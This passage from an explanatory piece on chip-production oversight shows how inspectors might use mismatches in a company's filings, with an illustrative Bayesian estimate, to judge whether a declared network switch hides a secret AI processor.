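| Record | What inspectors would expect | What they find |
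|---|---|---|
| PDK downloads | An update most months | Two downloads |
| Layout software | Dozens of licences for many months | Five licences for three months |
| Circuit blocks | Fast links for a switch | Fast links and an HBM interface |

None of this proves cheating. The company may have hired outside engineers and may want the HBM interface for a later product. But the switch could also be a decoy for an AI processor that would be printed from secret masks carrying the switch's codes.

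Inspectors can use the number of mismatches to estimate the probability that a filing is false. Suppose that one filing in 1,000 is false, and that each of these mismatches appears in 80 percent of false filings but only 5 percent of honest ones. Each mismatch then multiplies the odds that the filing is false by 80/5 = 16. One mismatch raises the probability from 0.1 percent to about 1.6 percent, two raise it to about 20 percent, and three to about 80 percent.

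The 80 percent figure would be too high here, because the first two mismatches probably have the same cause. A company that hired outside engineers would have few PDK downloads and few software licences, whether or not it was honest. Counting the two mismatches as one lowers the probability to about 20 percent. The percentages used in this calculation are invented, and an inspectorate would need several years of ordinary filings to measure the real ones.

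The inspectors next ask the company who drew the layout. It names a design-service firm, whose contract lists two tape-outs, one for the switch and one for a different customer's 750 mm² processor with four HBM interfaces. The processor is not in the registry. The fab should now have to stop using every mask registered to the company, and inspectors should examine the half-finished wafers in the company's lots.

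If the firm's government had told it to hide the second contract, inspectors would still have the HBM licence, provided the vendor was in another country. They could then check a few tiles on each of the switch's masks. At half an hour per mask, one inspection machine could check a set of 80 in 40 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend following up a one-in-five chance of finding a secret AI chip.
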